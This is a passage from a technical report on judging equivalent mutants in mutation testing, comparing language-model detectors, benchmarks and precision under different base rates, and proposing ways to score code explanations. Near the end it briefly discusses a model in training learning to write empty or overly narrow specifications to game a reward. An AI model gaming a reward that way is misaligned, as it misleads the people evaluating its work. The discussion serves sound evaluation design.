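- An agent writes tests, runs them on both programs and tries to kill the mutant, and may call it equivalent if it believes that no test can.

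The wording of the question can affect the answer. The prompt in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* defines equivalent programs as those that give the same output for the same input. The prompt in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* asks whether two versions will always do "exactly the same thing", which a model could reasonably take to include running time. Meta's prompt also asks the model to explain how the behaviour can differ if its answer is no. Someone can check a "no" by turning that explanation into a test, but they can't check a "yes" this way.

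### Results on labelled mutants

The first large comparison, *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested ten models on 3,302 pairs of Java methods, each an original and its mutant. The 2026 extension, *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, added 1,088 pairs in C and three newer models. Both used pairs from MutantBench, a collection of labelled mutants from earlier studies, with half for training and half for testing.

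The results use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For equivalent mutants, precision is the share of "equivalent" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of equivalent mutants that the method finds. The researchers calculated each measure separately for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, then averaged the two values.

| Set-up | Model | F1, Java | F1, C |
|---|---|---|---|
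| Yes/no prompt | GPT-3.5 | 59% | 30% |
| Yes/no prompt | GPT-4 | 54% | 19% |
| Prompt with three worked examples | GPT-4 | 56% | 24% |
| Same yes/no prompt after fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 | 82% | 89% |
| Classifier on embeddings from an unchanged model | CodeT5+ | 82% | 71% |
| Classifier and embedding model trained together | CodeT5+ | 86% | 92% |
| Classifier and embedding model trained together | UniXCoder | 87% | 88% |

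Fine-tuning helped far more than worked examples, and small models trained for the task beat GPT-4. One of them, UniXCoder, has 110 million parameters and took about 0.04 seconds per Java pair. However, all the models tested are old, and the study did not include any that reason step by step before answering.

With the yes/no prompt, GPT-4 answered "not equivalent" almost every time. It recognized only 23 of the 249 equivalent mutants in the Java test set and 23 of the 453 in the C test set. It also raised few false alarms, calling 24 of the 1,401 non-equivalent mutants equivalent in Java and 2 of the 91 in C. These counts are not published figures, but were calculated from the published averages, which are precise enough to recover them.

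The fine-tuned UniXCoder found 160 of the 249 equivalent Java mutants and raised 9 false alarms. In C, the fine-tuned CodeT5+ found 438 of the 453 equivalent mutants but raised false alarms on 11 of the 91 non-equivalent ones (12%). CodeT5+ had a higher F1 score in C than UniXCoder had in Java, but its false-alarm rate was almost twenty times as high.

### Why the scores may not hold elsewhere

The Java mutants come from 328 methods in 19 programs, and the C mutants from 18 programs. The researchers checked by hand that no test data had leaked into the training set, but they split the data by mutant, not by program. With about ten mutants per Java method, a typical test mutant would have about five others from the same method in the training set. A model could learn facts about that method, such as that a variable is never negative, and reuse them in the test, so the results do not show how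 well a model would do on a new program.

The mix of mutants also helps the models score well. About five in six of the C pairs are equivalent, compared with a median of about 3% in the Java projects that Kushigian and colleagues studied. Two operators that often produce equivalent mutants, AOIS and one that inserts absolute values, account for 377 of the 544 C test pairs. The fine-tuned CodeT5+ classified all 146 absolute-value mutants correctly, as did an older classifier whose inputs include the operator's name. A model could get this result by learning that such mutants are nearly always equivalent, which wouldn't help it judge mutants from a tool that doesn't use that operator.

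Averaging the F1 score over both classes keeps a method from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. A method that called every C mutant equivalent would be right 83% of the time, but its averaged F1 score would be only 45%. CodeBERT without fine-tuning had exactly the same precision, recall and F1 score as this method would.

The comparison with compilers is misleading because the researchers counted every pair that failed to compile as an error. The headline 558% improvement of language models over compilers in C therefore mostly reflects code that would not compile. Counting those pairs as errors gave gcc an F1 score of 10% in C, worse than answering "equivalent" every time or "non-equivalent" every time. When the researchers instead assigned random labels to those pairs, gcc's score rose to 47%. When they treated the pairs as non-equivalent and looked only at "equivalent"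 verdicts, the compilers' precision was 100%, as expected from comparing compiled files.

One of the researchers also sorted 129 errors by cause. The largest group, 37 errors, involved language rules, mainly the side effects of `++` and `--`. Another 33 involved comparisons that overlap only partly, such as `>=` and `==`, and 32 involved a constraint set earlier in the method. M1 and M2 in the C function depend on these kinds of detail. In one case, the model called a mutant equivalent even though the mutant changed "at least the minimum separation" to "exactly the minimum separation" in code for avoiding aircraft collisions.

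### Meta's detector and its comment filter

The system at Meta uses language models to insert simulated privacy faults into Kotlin code and write tests that catch them. Before the system tries to write a test for a mutant, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters judges whether the mutant is equivalent. To evaluate this judge, the researchers analysed 381 mutants by hand and found 137 (36%) equivalent.

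When "unsure" answers counted as "equivalent", the judge had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. Leaving out the unsure answers raised precision to 0.97 and lowered recall to 0.44. With a rule-based filter that stripped added comments and caught identical code, precision was 0.95 and recall was 0.96.

As the researchers point out, those last two numbers do not show that the model is good at judging equivalence. A quarter of all the mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code. In the hand-checked sample, 93 of the 381 differed only in a comment, often one describing a bug that was not there. Such comments misled the judge, but a program can delete them before comparing the code. Most of the other mutants were easy too, and the person labelling them had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381.

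The labels also follow the rule of weak mutation testing, under which even M1 is not equivalent. That rule is stricter than a scoring method for explanations would need.

Any method that uses mutants written by a language model should adopt the comment filter. It takes almost no effort, and a comment that mentions a bug could mislead the explanation judge as well.

### An agent that must try to kill the mutant

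A model that can run code should have better evidence for judging equivalence than one that only reads it. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, using GPT-4o-mini on 7,380 mutants of ten Python projects. In the most elaborate set-up, the model predicted an input on which the original and the mutant would differ, ran an experiment on both, drew a conclusion and tried again, for up to ten rounds. It could call the mutant equivalent at any point, with reasons. The researchers then had it keep trying to kill the mutant, so they could check the claim.

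At least one set-up called 2,427 of the mutants equivalent. Most of these claims were wrong:

| What happened to the mutants called equivalent | Number |
|---|---|
| Killed by a test written for that mutant | 1,086 |
| Killed by a test written for another mutant | 599 |
| Still alive after all the tests | 742 |
| Total | 2,427 |

Tests therefore disproved at least 69% of the claims. The researchers examined 122 of the remaining 742 mutants and found that simple tests could kill 98, leaving 24 they considered equivalent. Scaling up from this sample, they estimate that about 146 of the original 2,427 mutants, or 6%, were truly equivalent. The estimate is rough because they sampled up to five mutants per project and set-up instead of drawing evenly from all 742, but this does not affect the 1,685 claims that tests had already disproved.

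Of the 43 survivors examined that no set-up had flagged as equivalent, 4 (9%) were in fact equivalent, compared with 20% of the flagged survivors. The model's claim was therefore only weak evidence of equivalence.

The agent seems to have treated its failure to find a test as evidence that none existed. A simpler set-up that just asked for a test and sent back the errors killed about as many mutants and claimed equivalence far less often. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and a stronger one would presumably find more of the tests. Another easy improvement for any model, suggested by the 599 mutants, is to run every test on every mutant before considering the agent's verdict.

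### Which way the models lean

Two benchmarks from 2025 test newer models, though their program pairs are not ordinary mutants. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has 2,400 pairs, half equivalent and half not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 17 models, with an overall accuracy of 78.0%.

| How the two programs differ | Language | o3-mini | Average of 17 models |
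|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | Python | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| Code rewritten by an aggressive optimizer | x86-64 assembly | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Different solutions to the same task | Python | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| Different solutions with renamed variables | Python | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| Some code removed | C | 68.8% | 47.9% |
| Restructured for a graphics processor | CUDA | 59.0% | 52.4% |

The category with removed code is the most similar to mutation by deletion. The researchers took programs averaging 541 lines and removed either code that could never run or code that did run. The average model did slightly worse than guessing in this category. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference on the benchmark as a whole, and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.0% to 62.5%.

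Models tended to call two programs non-equivalent when they looked very different. o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the non-equivalent CUDA pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. But a mutant looks almost identical to its original, so we can infer little from this bias about how a model would judge mutants.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) uses program pairs that are closer to the mutants discussed in this report. Part of its benchmark starts with two copies of a correct Python program and makes one to five changes. Each type of change has a harmless version and a harmful one. For example, negating an `if` condition preserves the program's behavior if the two branches are also swapped, but breaks the program otherwise. The researchers kept a "harmless" pair only if both programs passed all the tests, and a "harmful" pair only if the changed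 program failed at least one. The results below are for 200 pairs of each kind.

| Model | Harmless changes recognized | Harmful changes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 99.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 90.5% | 93.0% |

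The older models mostly called near-copies equivalent, regardless of what had changed. GPT-5.1 was much better balanced but still had a false-alarm rate of 7%. Real mutants could be harder, because they contain only one change, whereas a harmful pair here can contain several. Some of the harmful changes were easy to spot, such as renaming a variable in one place but not another. Excluding changes of this type lowered the share of harmful pairs that GPT-4o recognized from 81.0% to 75.5%.

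A model's bias can also reverse when the material changes. DeepSeek-Coder called almost all of these near-copies equivalent, but when Oza and colleagues tested it on the Python pairs from *EquiBench*, it called almost everything non-equivalent, including programs that differed only in variable names. The F1 score for C in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* implies that a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder recognized only 20 of 453 equivalent mutants. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this, so it is risky to apply a false-alarm rate from one of these studies to a new prompt or a new set of mutants.

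### Why precision depends on how common equivalent mutants are

Even if a model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would not. Let *b* be the share of the judged mutants that are equivalent, *r* the recall on equivalent mutants, and *f* the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an "equivalent" verdict is right is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a model has a recall of 47%, as at Meta, and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 1,000 mutants of which 250 are equivalent, it correctly flags about 118 as equivalent and wrongly flags about 38, so 76% of its flags are right. If only 30 of the 1,000 are equivalent, a model with the same recall and false-alarm rate correctly flags about 14 and wrongly flags about 49, so only 23% of its flags are right.

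The next table shows the same calculation with the measured rates. The results assume that each model would make errors at the same rate on new mutants.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flag right if 25% are equivalent | Flag right if 3% are equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, "unsure" counts as "equivalent" | 47% | 7.7% | 67% | 16% |
| Meta, "unsure" left out | 44% | 1.0% | 94% | 58% |
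| Fine-tuned UniXCoder, Java | 64% | 0.6% | 97% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned CodeT5+, C | 97% | 12% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, near-copies in Python | 90.5% | 7.0% | 81% | 29% |

When 3% of mutants are equivalent, the false-alarm rate matters most. CodeT5+ has the highest F1 score but nearly the lowest precision, because its training data contained few non-equivalent mutants. The false-alarm rates are uncertain, particularly Meta's 1.0%, which comes from 2 errors in 207.

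A scoring method can tolerate some wrong flags. With 30 equivalent mutants in 1,000 and the rates in the worked example, removing every flagged mutant leaves about 937, of which 16 are equivalent. This raises the best possible score for a correct explanation from 97% to 98.3%. It also removes about 49 useful mutants, or 5% of the total, which would matter little if they were a random 5%.

Running the tests first avoids most of that loss, because a killed mutant is already known not to be equivalent. In the earlier example with 1,000 mutants, 50 are equivalent and the tests kill 800. A model asked about all 1,000 would wrongly flag about 48 as equivalent. If it judged only the 200 survivors, it would wrongly flag about 8, and 76% of its flags would be right.

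That calculation is probably optimistic, because the non-equivalent survivors are the ones whose differences are hardest to find. If the model's false-alarm rate on them were 15% instead of 5%, only about half of its flags would be right. In the study by Straubinger and colleagues, only 20% of the flagged mutants in the final sample were equivalent, even after the tests had killed the mutants that were easy to detect.

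### When both judges miss the same change

The mutants a model wrongly removes are unlikely to be a random sample. If it fails to detect what a mutation does when it checks for equivalence, it may also fail to detect it when it judges whether an explanation still fits.

M3, which counts tabs as well as spaces, is an example. In the earlier scoring of the C function, the explanation judge noticed this change, and M3 separated the correct explanation from the explanation "counts the leading whitespace". If a model asked about equivalence misses the change, the scoring method removes M3 as equivalent. With M1 and M2 also gone, only M4 remains, and both explanations score 1/1.

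Now suppose the same model judges the explanations and misses the change there too. If M3 stayed in, the model would accept it for both explanations, and each would score 1/2. With M3 removed, both get perfect scores, so they tie either way and their ranking does not change. But removing M3 makes the judge's mistake harder to notice. A score of 1/2 for a correct explanation would give someone a reason to look at M3, and a test with a tab would then reveal the mistake.

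Wrongly removing non-equivalent mutants can have a large effect on a score. Suppose a vague explanation fits 100 of 1,000 non-equivalent mutants, and the equivalence judge wrongly removes 50 of the 1,000. If the removals are random, they include about 5 of the 100, and the explanation still fits about 10% of the rest. If all 50 come from those 100, the explanation fits 50 of the remaining 950, or 5.3%. Its recorded failure rate almost halves, although the explanation hasn't changed.

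Some evidence suggests that a single model can make both mistakes. In experiments by Khatib and colleagues, GPT-4 described a function as returning the smallest element of a heap even after a mutation made it return the last element. A model that reads the code this way would probably call the mutant equivalent and also judge that it matches the explanation "returns the smallest element".

Li and colleagues give a similar example with o3-mini. It correctly judged two CUDA programs equivalent, but gave the same answer after the researchers removed a line that makes parallel threads wait for each other. Without that line, a thread can read data before another has finished writing it. When given a hint about the removed lines, o3-mini got this pair and a similar one right. An equivalence judge should therefore see exactly which lines have changed, but the explanation judge should not, because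 knowing where to look could lead it to report a mismatch that is not there.

A model can have the same weakness even when its verdict is correct. Oza and colleagues read the reasoning that models gave for pairs of programs that used different algorithms and in which one program had been broken. Many of the "not equivalent" verdicts were correct, but the reasoning cited the harmless difference in algorithm and did not mention the actual fault. Such a model could score well on equivalence and still be unable to tell whether an explanation fits the broken program.

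None of these cases measures how often the two mistakes coincide. Overlap between different equivalence judges is easier to count, but also easy to misread as a strong shared blind spot. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, the fine-tuned UniXCoder made about 100 errors in Java, and only 8 were unique to it among the five set-ups compared. Most of its errors would coincide with another set-up's by chance, because the other four each missed between 45% and 78% of the equivalent mutants (calculated from the published averages).

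A researcher could measure with little effort how often the two judgments are wrong about the same mutant. Mutants that a sound test has killed are known to be non-equivalent, so the researcher could ask one model whether each is equivalent, and ask the same model or another whether a correct explanation of the original program fits it. Suppose that out of 1,000 killed mutants, the first judge labels 50 equivalent and the second wrongly accepts 100. If their errors were unrelated, both would misjudge about 5 mutants. An overlap of 30 or 40 would show that they tend to fail on the same mutants, at least among those that tests can kill. Repeating the measurement with judges from different model families would show whether using two models reduces the overlap.

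## Mutants that differ only on inputs that cannot occur or in details an explanation may omit

Tests, solvers and language models can help show whether a mutant ever behaves differently, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. For example, M2 returns a different number for some negative values of `n`. Whether a correct explanation should lose a mark for accepting M2 depends on whether callers may pass a negative length.

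### Choosing the inputs and effects that count

Before they could label their mutants, Kushigian and colleagues had to decide, for example, whether a mutant is equivalent if only reflection can reveal the change. Reflection is a Java feature that lets a program access its own private fields and methods. At the extreme, a test could read the whole state of the Java virtual machine and detect any change.

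They decided that a test may use only the program's public interface and its package-private one, which is open to other code in the same package. Tests may create a subclass to read protected fields, but they may not use reflection or measure time. A mutant is equivalent if no such test can distinguish it from the original.

If tests could measure time, the EMS rule for Java `equals` methods would no longer be safe, because removing the shortcut makes the method slower without changing its answer. Tests that used reflection could call a private method with arguments that the rest of the program never passes. A looser definition of equivalence might ignore the wording of log messages, so some mutants that now count as different would become equivalent.

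The choice can be written as a rule. Let *L* be the set of legal inputs. Let *O*(*P*, *x*) be the effects that count when program *P* runs on input *x*, such as the returned value, changes to the caller's data, an error, or a failure to finish. An explanation of *P* may accept the mutant *M* without penalty if

*O*(*M*, *x*) = *O*(*P*, *x*) for every *x* in *L*

A mutant counts as different if even one legal input gives a different result. Adding inputs to *L* or effects to *O* can make an equivalent mutant count as different, but never the reverse. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) similarly defines a program as buggy only if it departs from the intended behaviour on at least one valid input, and every mutant in its experiments had to do so.

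### Unreachable code and illegal inputs

M2's changed line runs on every call, unlike unreachable code, which never runs whatever the caller passes. The change goes undetected only because the inputs that would expose it cannot occur.

This matters when a program grows, because a new caller could pass a negative length without anyone editing the function, while dead code stays unreachable until someone edits the condition that guards it. A stored verdict on M2 should therefore include the assumption that `n` is at least 0.

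Under the definition used by Kushigian and colleagues, a public Java version of M2 would not be equivalent, because a test could pass −1. (The similar mutant in their study avoids this problem because its limit is the length of a string, which cannot be negative.) The best evidence that negative values are illegal in M2 is the meaning of `n`, the maximum number of characters to examine. A negative maximum makes no sense. That is a good reason to treat M2 as near-equivalent, though documentation ruling out negative values would be better evidence.

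If the C function began with `if (n < 0) return 0;`, negative lengths would be legal, because the author would have defined a result for them. M2 would become equivalent on every input, since the check would return before the loop. But a mutant that changed the check to return 1 would count, and a complete explanation would have to cover what happens when `n` is negative.

A line such as `assert n >= 0` in Python usually means that the programmer believes `n` will never be negative, and Python skips assertions when it runs with optimization on. A scoring method shouldn't require an explanation to describe what happens when such an assertion fails.

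### Where the limits on inputs come from

Types are the most reliable source of information about which inputs can occur, where the compiler enforces them. If the C function had declared both `i` and `n` as unsigned integers, which cannot be negative, M2 would be equivalent to the original. But types express only simple limits, and Python does not enforce its type hints. In HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks, each with a written precondition, Richter and Wehrheim count 104 tasks with no type hints for the inputs and 92 with preconditions that go beyond types.

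Documentation can express more, if it exists. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) found a docstring, the description at the top of a Python function, in only 34.2% of the methods in its five projects. A docstring may also leave out the limits on a function's inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) complains that benchmark descriptions often omit such limits, for example that only positive integers are allowed. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) calls a precondition partial if it captures only some of the intended limits. Partial preconditions are easier to write, but a checker using one may report an error only because the program received an input it was never meant to handle.

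A class invariant is a condition that holds for every object of a class between method calls. In one mutant that Kushigian and colleagues labelled, `true` replaces the test `this.lexer != null`. The mutant is equivalent because the class never leaves `lexer` null. Confirming this requires checking every method that can set the field, and Kushigian and colleagues found that such invariants often had little or no documentation.

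Callers are good evidence if they can all be found. That is realistic for a private function, whose callers are usually in the same file, but nobody can list all the callers of a public library.

Benchmarks are the most convenient source because the limits are already written as code. Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ by adding many more tests to an older benchmark, HumanEval, along with assertions such as `assert n > 0`. They discarded every generated input that violated an assertion, because two correct programs may treat such an input differently.

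These assertions can exclude inputs that the code handles correctly. Task 59 asks for the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not itself prime. A simple solution tries every divisor from 2 up to *n*. A mutant that stops at *n* − 1 gives the same answer unless *n* is prime, so the benchmark's precondition makes it near-equivalent. The simple solution also works for primes, so without the "not prime" condition, the mutant would be an ordinary bug.

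Language models can suggest missing preconditions. Richter and Wehrheim had models write specifications for HumanEval+ tasks and used CrossHair, a Python verifier, to search for violations. They counted a specification as unsound if it failed on the reference solution or admitted an input that the reference precondition excludes. Asking GPT-5 for preconditions as well as postconditions raised the share of its specifications that were sound from 13.0% to 81.1%. Even then, between 10% and 12% of each model's specifications admitted excluded inputs.

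If the precondition used in scoring admits inputs that cannot occur, the method will again penalize explanations falsely. If it excludes legal inputs, the method will miss explanations that are wrong about those inputs.

People sometimes restrict the inputs only to make checking easier. Efremidis, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Coverage of Prolog Programs Using Mutation Testing*, discuss testing every input in a small set and treating a mutant as equivalent if no difference appears. For the C function, we could take every three-character string made of spaces, tabs and the letter "a", with `n` from 0 to 3. These 108 calls would expose M3 and M4 but show no difference for M1 or M2. They would also show no difference for the mutant that stores `i` in a single byte and hangs on 256 leading spaces, which is a legal input. Efremidis and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but would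 rather lose a useful mutant than keep an equivalent one. A scoring method that also excludes mutants on this basis should label them as unresolved, since nobody has shown that they are equivalent.

### Legal or merely rare

An alternative is to weight each mutant by the share of calls in ordinary use on which it and the original give different results. The weighted score is the total weight of the rejected mutants divided by the total weight of all mutants. If no caller ever passes a negative length, M2 has zero weight and doesn't affect the score, so nobody has to decide whether negative lengths are legal.

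Suppose M4 gives a different result on 60% of calls and M3 on 0.5%, because few strings have a tab before the first visible character. The wrong explanation, "it counts the leading whitespace", accepts M3 and rejects M4. It scores 60/60.5, or 99.2%, if the mutants are weighted by these percentages, but only 1/2 if every mutant that differs on a legal input counts equally.

Weighting is defensible because most people who read the wrong explanation would never be misled by it. The 99.2% figure therefore describes its everyday usefulness quite well. Counting mutants equally could also reward explanations that list obscure cases nobody asked about. That risk is limited, because a correct general statement covers rare cases without listing them. For example, "It counts the spaces" rules out M3 without mentioning tabs. An explanation needs extra words only where the original treats some inputs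 specially.

The main problem with weights is that they reduce the penalty for mistakes about rare legal inputs, where careful readers most need help. An input that is rare for one caller may be routine for another, and an attacker can choose it. Few programs come with records of how people use them, so the weights would often come from whatever generator produced the test inputs. A generator that never produces tabs would give M3 zero weight.

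Liu and colleagues show how much a small set of typical inputs can miss. HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per task, and HumanEval+ has 764. With the added tests, the largest drop in language models' measured pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. In one task, the function must return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. Python often lists small numbers in a set in ascending order anyway, so the program passed the original tests. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1]. Describing that program as "returns the common elements in sorted order" would be wrong, but frequency weights based on the original tests would not penalize the mistake.

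It seems best to count a mutant only if it differs from the original program on some legal input, and to report results for common and rare inputs separately. Readers can then see when an explanation is reliable for common inputs but wrong about rare ones.

### Details a summary may leave out

A mutant can also be near-equivalent when it behaves differently on legal inputs, but only in a detail the explanation was not asked to describe. For example, a function might return the longest word in a list, choosing the first if there is a tie. Changing `>` to `>=` in its comparison makes it return the last of the tied words instead. "It returns the longest word" is true of both versions. That explanation should not lose a mark if the task was to say what the function is for, but it is incomplete if the task was to specify the result for every legal input.

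A request to explain code "in plain English", like the one Khatib and colleagues used, does not specify which of these a model should do.

One of the failures Khatib and colleagues recorded involves `find`, a function from a union-find structure, which tracks the group each item belongs to. Each group has one item as its root, and `find` follows links from an item until it reaches the root. The original function ends with `return i`, but the mutant ends with a bare `return`, so in Python it returns `None`. Both of GPT-4's summaries contain the phrase "recursively finds the root", and neither mentions a return value. Khatib and colleagues treat both summaries as accurate but too imprecise to reveal the change.

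That is generous to the second summary. The mutant never returns a root to its caller, because every recursive call ends in `None`. In ordinary English, a function that "finds the root" makes the root available, so the statement is false of the mutant. A judge comparing the original's summary with the mutant should reject the mutant, and the summary would receive its mark. A summary can safely omit a return value only if the reader can infer it from the rest of the summary.

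Scoring mutants that change constants requires similar care. Another of their programs is a hash map, which stores values under keys and grows when the number of entries divided by its capacity exceeds 0.7. Changing 0.7 to 0.8 would affect only speed and memory, so an explanation of what the map stores could ignore it. The actual mutant multiplies the number of entries by the capacity instead of dividing. GPT-4's summary still described the calculation as "size divided by capacity", which is wrong.

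A summary that left out the rule would avoid that error, but the mutant would still not be near-equivalent. Once the mutant's map holds an entry, every further insertion enlarges it. If each enlargement doubles the capacity, as is common, 30 insertions multiply it by about a billion and the program runs out of memory. Differences in running time and memory are therefore safe to ignore only if the program can still finish.

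Whether an explanation should rule out the merge sort mutant, which splits a list at a third of its length, depends on how the split is rounded and what the explanation claims. A version that rounds up still sorts every list, and on long lists it copies only about 9% more elements than an even split (calculated from the usual cost formula). "It sorts the list" and "it splits the list in two, sorts each part and merges them" are true of this version, but "it splits the list in half" is false. The actual mutant rounds down and probably fails on any two-element list. Every longer list eventually produces a two-element part, so even the vaguest explanation should rule out this mutant.

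Evaluators should fix the level of detail before anyone writes an explanation. The prompt could ask for "the returned value for every legal input, including ties, but not the method or the running time". The score would then exclude mutants that change only the method or the running time, but include the tie-breaking mutant. An explanation can be this precise without narrating the code line by line, since "it returns the first of the longest words" is only a few words longer than the vague version.

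### Regenerating code to see what a description leaves open

Readers may not notice what a description omits, because they fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Hamidi and colleagues use this effect to create mutants by having a language model describe a function and then write a new one from the description. Where the description is vague, the new code may differ from the original.

One example is a function that formats text as a comment. The original adds a space after the `#` unless the text already starts with a space or one of a few punctuation marks, such as `!` or `%`. The description mentioned punctuation but did not list the marks, and the regenerated function checked for `-`, `=` and `*` instead. The description is true of both programs, so it would be correct to judge this mutant consistent with it, but the description is inadequate for anyone who needs to know which marks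 matter.

The researchers took 40 faulty methods from open-source Python projects and had GPT-4o-mini write ten new versions of each from two kinds of description. The broad description gave only the method's purpose, while the precise one covered implementation details and specific behaviour.

| Result for the regenerated versions | Broad | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Ran, but gave a different result in some test | 70.75% | 65.5% |
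| Failed with a runtime error | 28.74% | 32.75% |
| Passed all tests without any observed difference | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Invalid code | 0.25% | 0% |

The precise descriptions helped surprisingly little. Only 8 of the 400 versions written from them showed no difference from the original, compared with 1 of 400 for the broad ones. Gaps in the descriptions can explain only some of the differences. Hamidi and colleagues suspect that many runtime errors occurred because the model lacked information about the surrounding project. The original methods also contained bugs, so a new version could differ because it was correct. A small model also makes mistakes even when the instructions are clear.

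Similar problems led Khatib and colleagues to reject regeneration as a way of scoring summaries, but regeneration could still help find omissions. When a regenerated program gives a different result on a legal input, a judge can check whether the description rules that result out. If it does, the model that wrote the code made a mistake. Otherwise, the description leaves the point open, and someone can decide whether the task required it.

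### Explanations that state their own limits

A good explanation often states the conditions under which it applies, as in "for a non-empty list, it returns the largest element". If the function is not meant to handle empty lists, this condition is accurate and useful. But a model could also add conditions to avoid being wrong. For example, the wrong explanation of the C function becomes true of the original with an added condition: "If the text contains no whitespace except spaces, it counts the leading whitespace."

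How much this helps depends on who decides which inputs are legal. The next table treats negative lengths as illegal, so only M3 and M4 count at first. In the last column, the scorer mistakenly uses each explanation's own limits as the definition of a legal input.

| Explanation | Limits taken from the program | Limits taken from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "If n is not negative, it counts the spaces at the start of the first n characters." | 2/2 | 2/2 |
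| "If the text contains no whitespace except spaces, it counts the leading whitespace." | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| "If n is 1 and the first character is the letter a, it returns 0." | 1/2 | 1/1 |

M3 differs from the original only when the text contains other whitespace. The last two explanations exclude such text, which removes M3 from the count, so all three get full marks. The legal inputs must therefore come from the program and its documentation, not from the explanation being scored.

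Even then, the last two explanations tie at 1/2, although the third gives almost no information. A second check is needed to measure how many legal inputs an explanation covers. The closest existing model is *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates specifications for Rust programs. It tests each specification, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition, on sample inputs paired with outputs. The specification must admit the input in every pair, then allow the output if it is correct and rule it out if it is wrong. As a result, a specification "cannot reject a wrong output merely by excluding a valid input".

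To test this check, the researchers took specifications that matched their references and made the preconditions too narrow, for example by changing `n >= 0` to `n > 0`. The pairs with correct outputs exposed 391 of the 394 changes. The changes were small and artificial, and the test cases included boundary values, which a carelessly chosen sample might miss.

A judge could receive a sample of legal inputs without their outputs and work out what the explanation predicts for each. The explanation would lose marks for wrong predictions and for inputs it does not cover, and the judge would record the two separately. An explanation should get credit for rejecting a mutant only if it covers a legal input on which the mutant contradicts it. The third explanation in the table would keep its mark for M4 but fail the coverage check on nearly every input.

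Rejecting only impossible limits would not be enough. *SpecRL* gives no reward to a specification with the precondition `requires false`, which excludes every input, because a model in training might otherwise learn to write such empty specifications instead of honest attempts that fail. But some inputs do meet the limit "n is 1 and the first character is the letter a", so it would pass a check for impossible limits.

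Without training pressure, models seem more likely to state too few limits than too many. Wang and colleagues could not prove 3,765 specifications equivalent to their references, although Verus, the verifier for Rust, had accepted them. Of these, 51.1% appeared to admit inputs that the reference excludes, and 16.2% appeared to exclude inputs that it admits. Both figures count failed proofs, some of which may not reflect a real difference. The models had also not been trained on this comparison, and a reward that made narrow claims safer could change the balance.

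The references can have mistakes too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of those. In an example from *Re:Form* (2025), a function searches a grid for a princess, and the reference precondition requires the grid to contain one. A trained model wrote a specification that also covered grids without a princess, which the researchers regard as an improvement. An explanation that covers more inputs than the reference should therefore lose marks only if running the original code shows that the extra claim is false.

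## Correcting the score when some mutants stay unresolved

Once evaluators have decided which inputs and effects count, they can sort a program's mutants by running checks in order of effort and certainty. Some mutants will still have neither a test that kills them nor a proof of equivalence, so evaluators need a rule for handling them in the score.

### Sorting the mutants

The order below is a proposal, based on the costs and error rates of the separate methods:

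1. Pattern rules and compiler comparison remove mutants that are almost certainly equivalent, at a cost of a few seconds each.
2. Tests, including generated ones, kill most of the rest.
3. A solver tries to kill the survivors or prove them equivalent.
4. A language model gives a verdict on whatever is left.

Each mutant is labelled killed, proved equivalent or unresolved. Nobody can check the model's verdict on an unresolved mutant, so the verdict does not change the label, but it helps estimate how likely the mutant is to be equivalent.

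The system in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* gives the model's verdict more weight. Of 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests, the system tried to write tests only for the 4,660 it judged non-equivalent. A wrong verdict in that system wastes an attempt at writing a test or loses a possible test, but in a scoring method it would change an explanation's score.

If every method is sound, the order of the first two steps affects only how much work is needed. So if a test kills a mutant that a compiler comparison also matches with the original, that is a sign that something has gone wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* reports a similar conflict. Records from the game used in the study showed tests killing six mutants of one class, but all six survived when the researchers reran the tests, and one turned out to be equivalent. The researchers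 suspected a temporary fault in the game and left the six out of part of their analysis.

Test runs can also save solver time. The method in *Using State Infection Conditions to Detect Equivalent Mutants* (2013) records which mutants alter the program's state while the tests run. The solver then checks only the mutants that the tests reached but that didn't alter the state, and tries to prove that no path to the changed code could make them alter it. Two-thirds of the equivalent mutants that Kushigian and colleagues labelled never alter the state, so this method is a good place to start. It would miss M1, which always alters `i`, so M1 needs a check that compares outputs.

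### Why the labels come first

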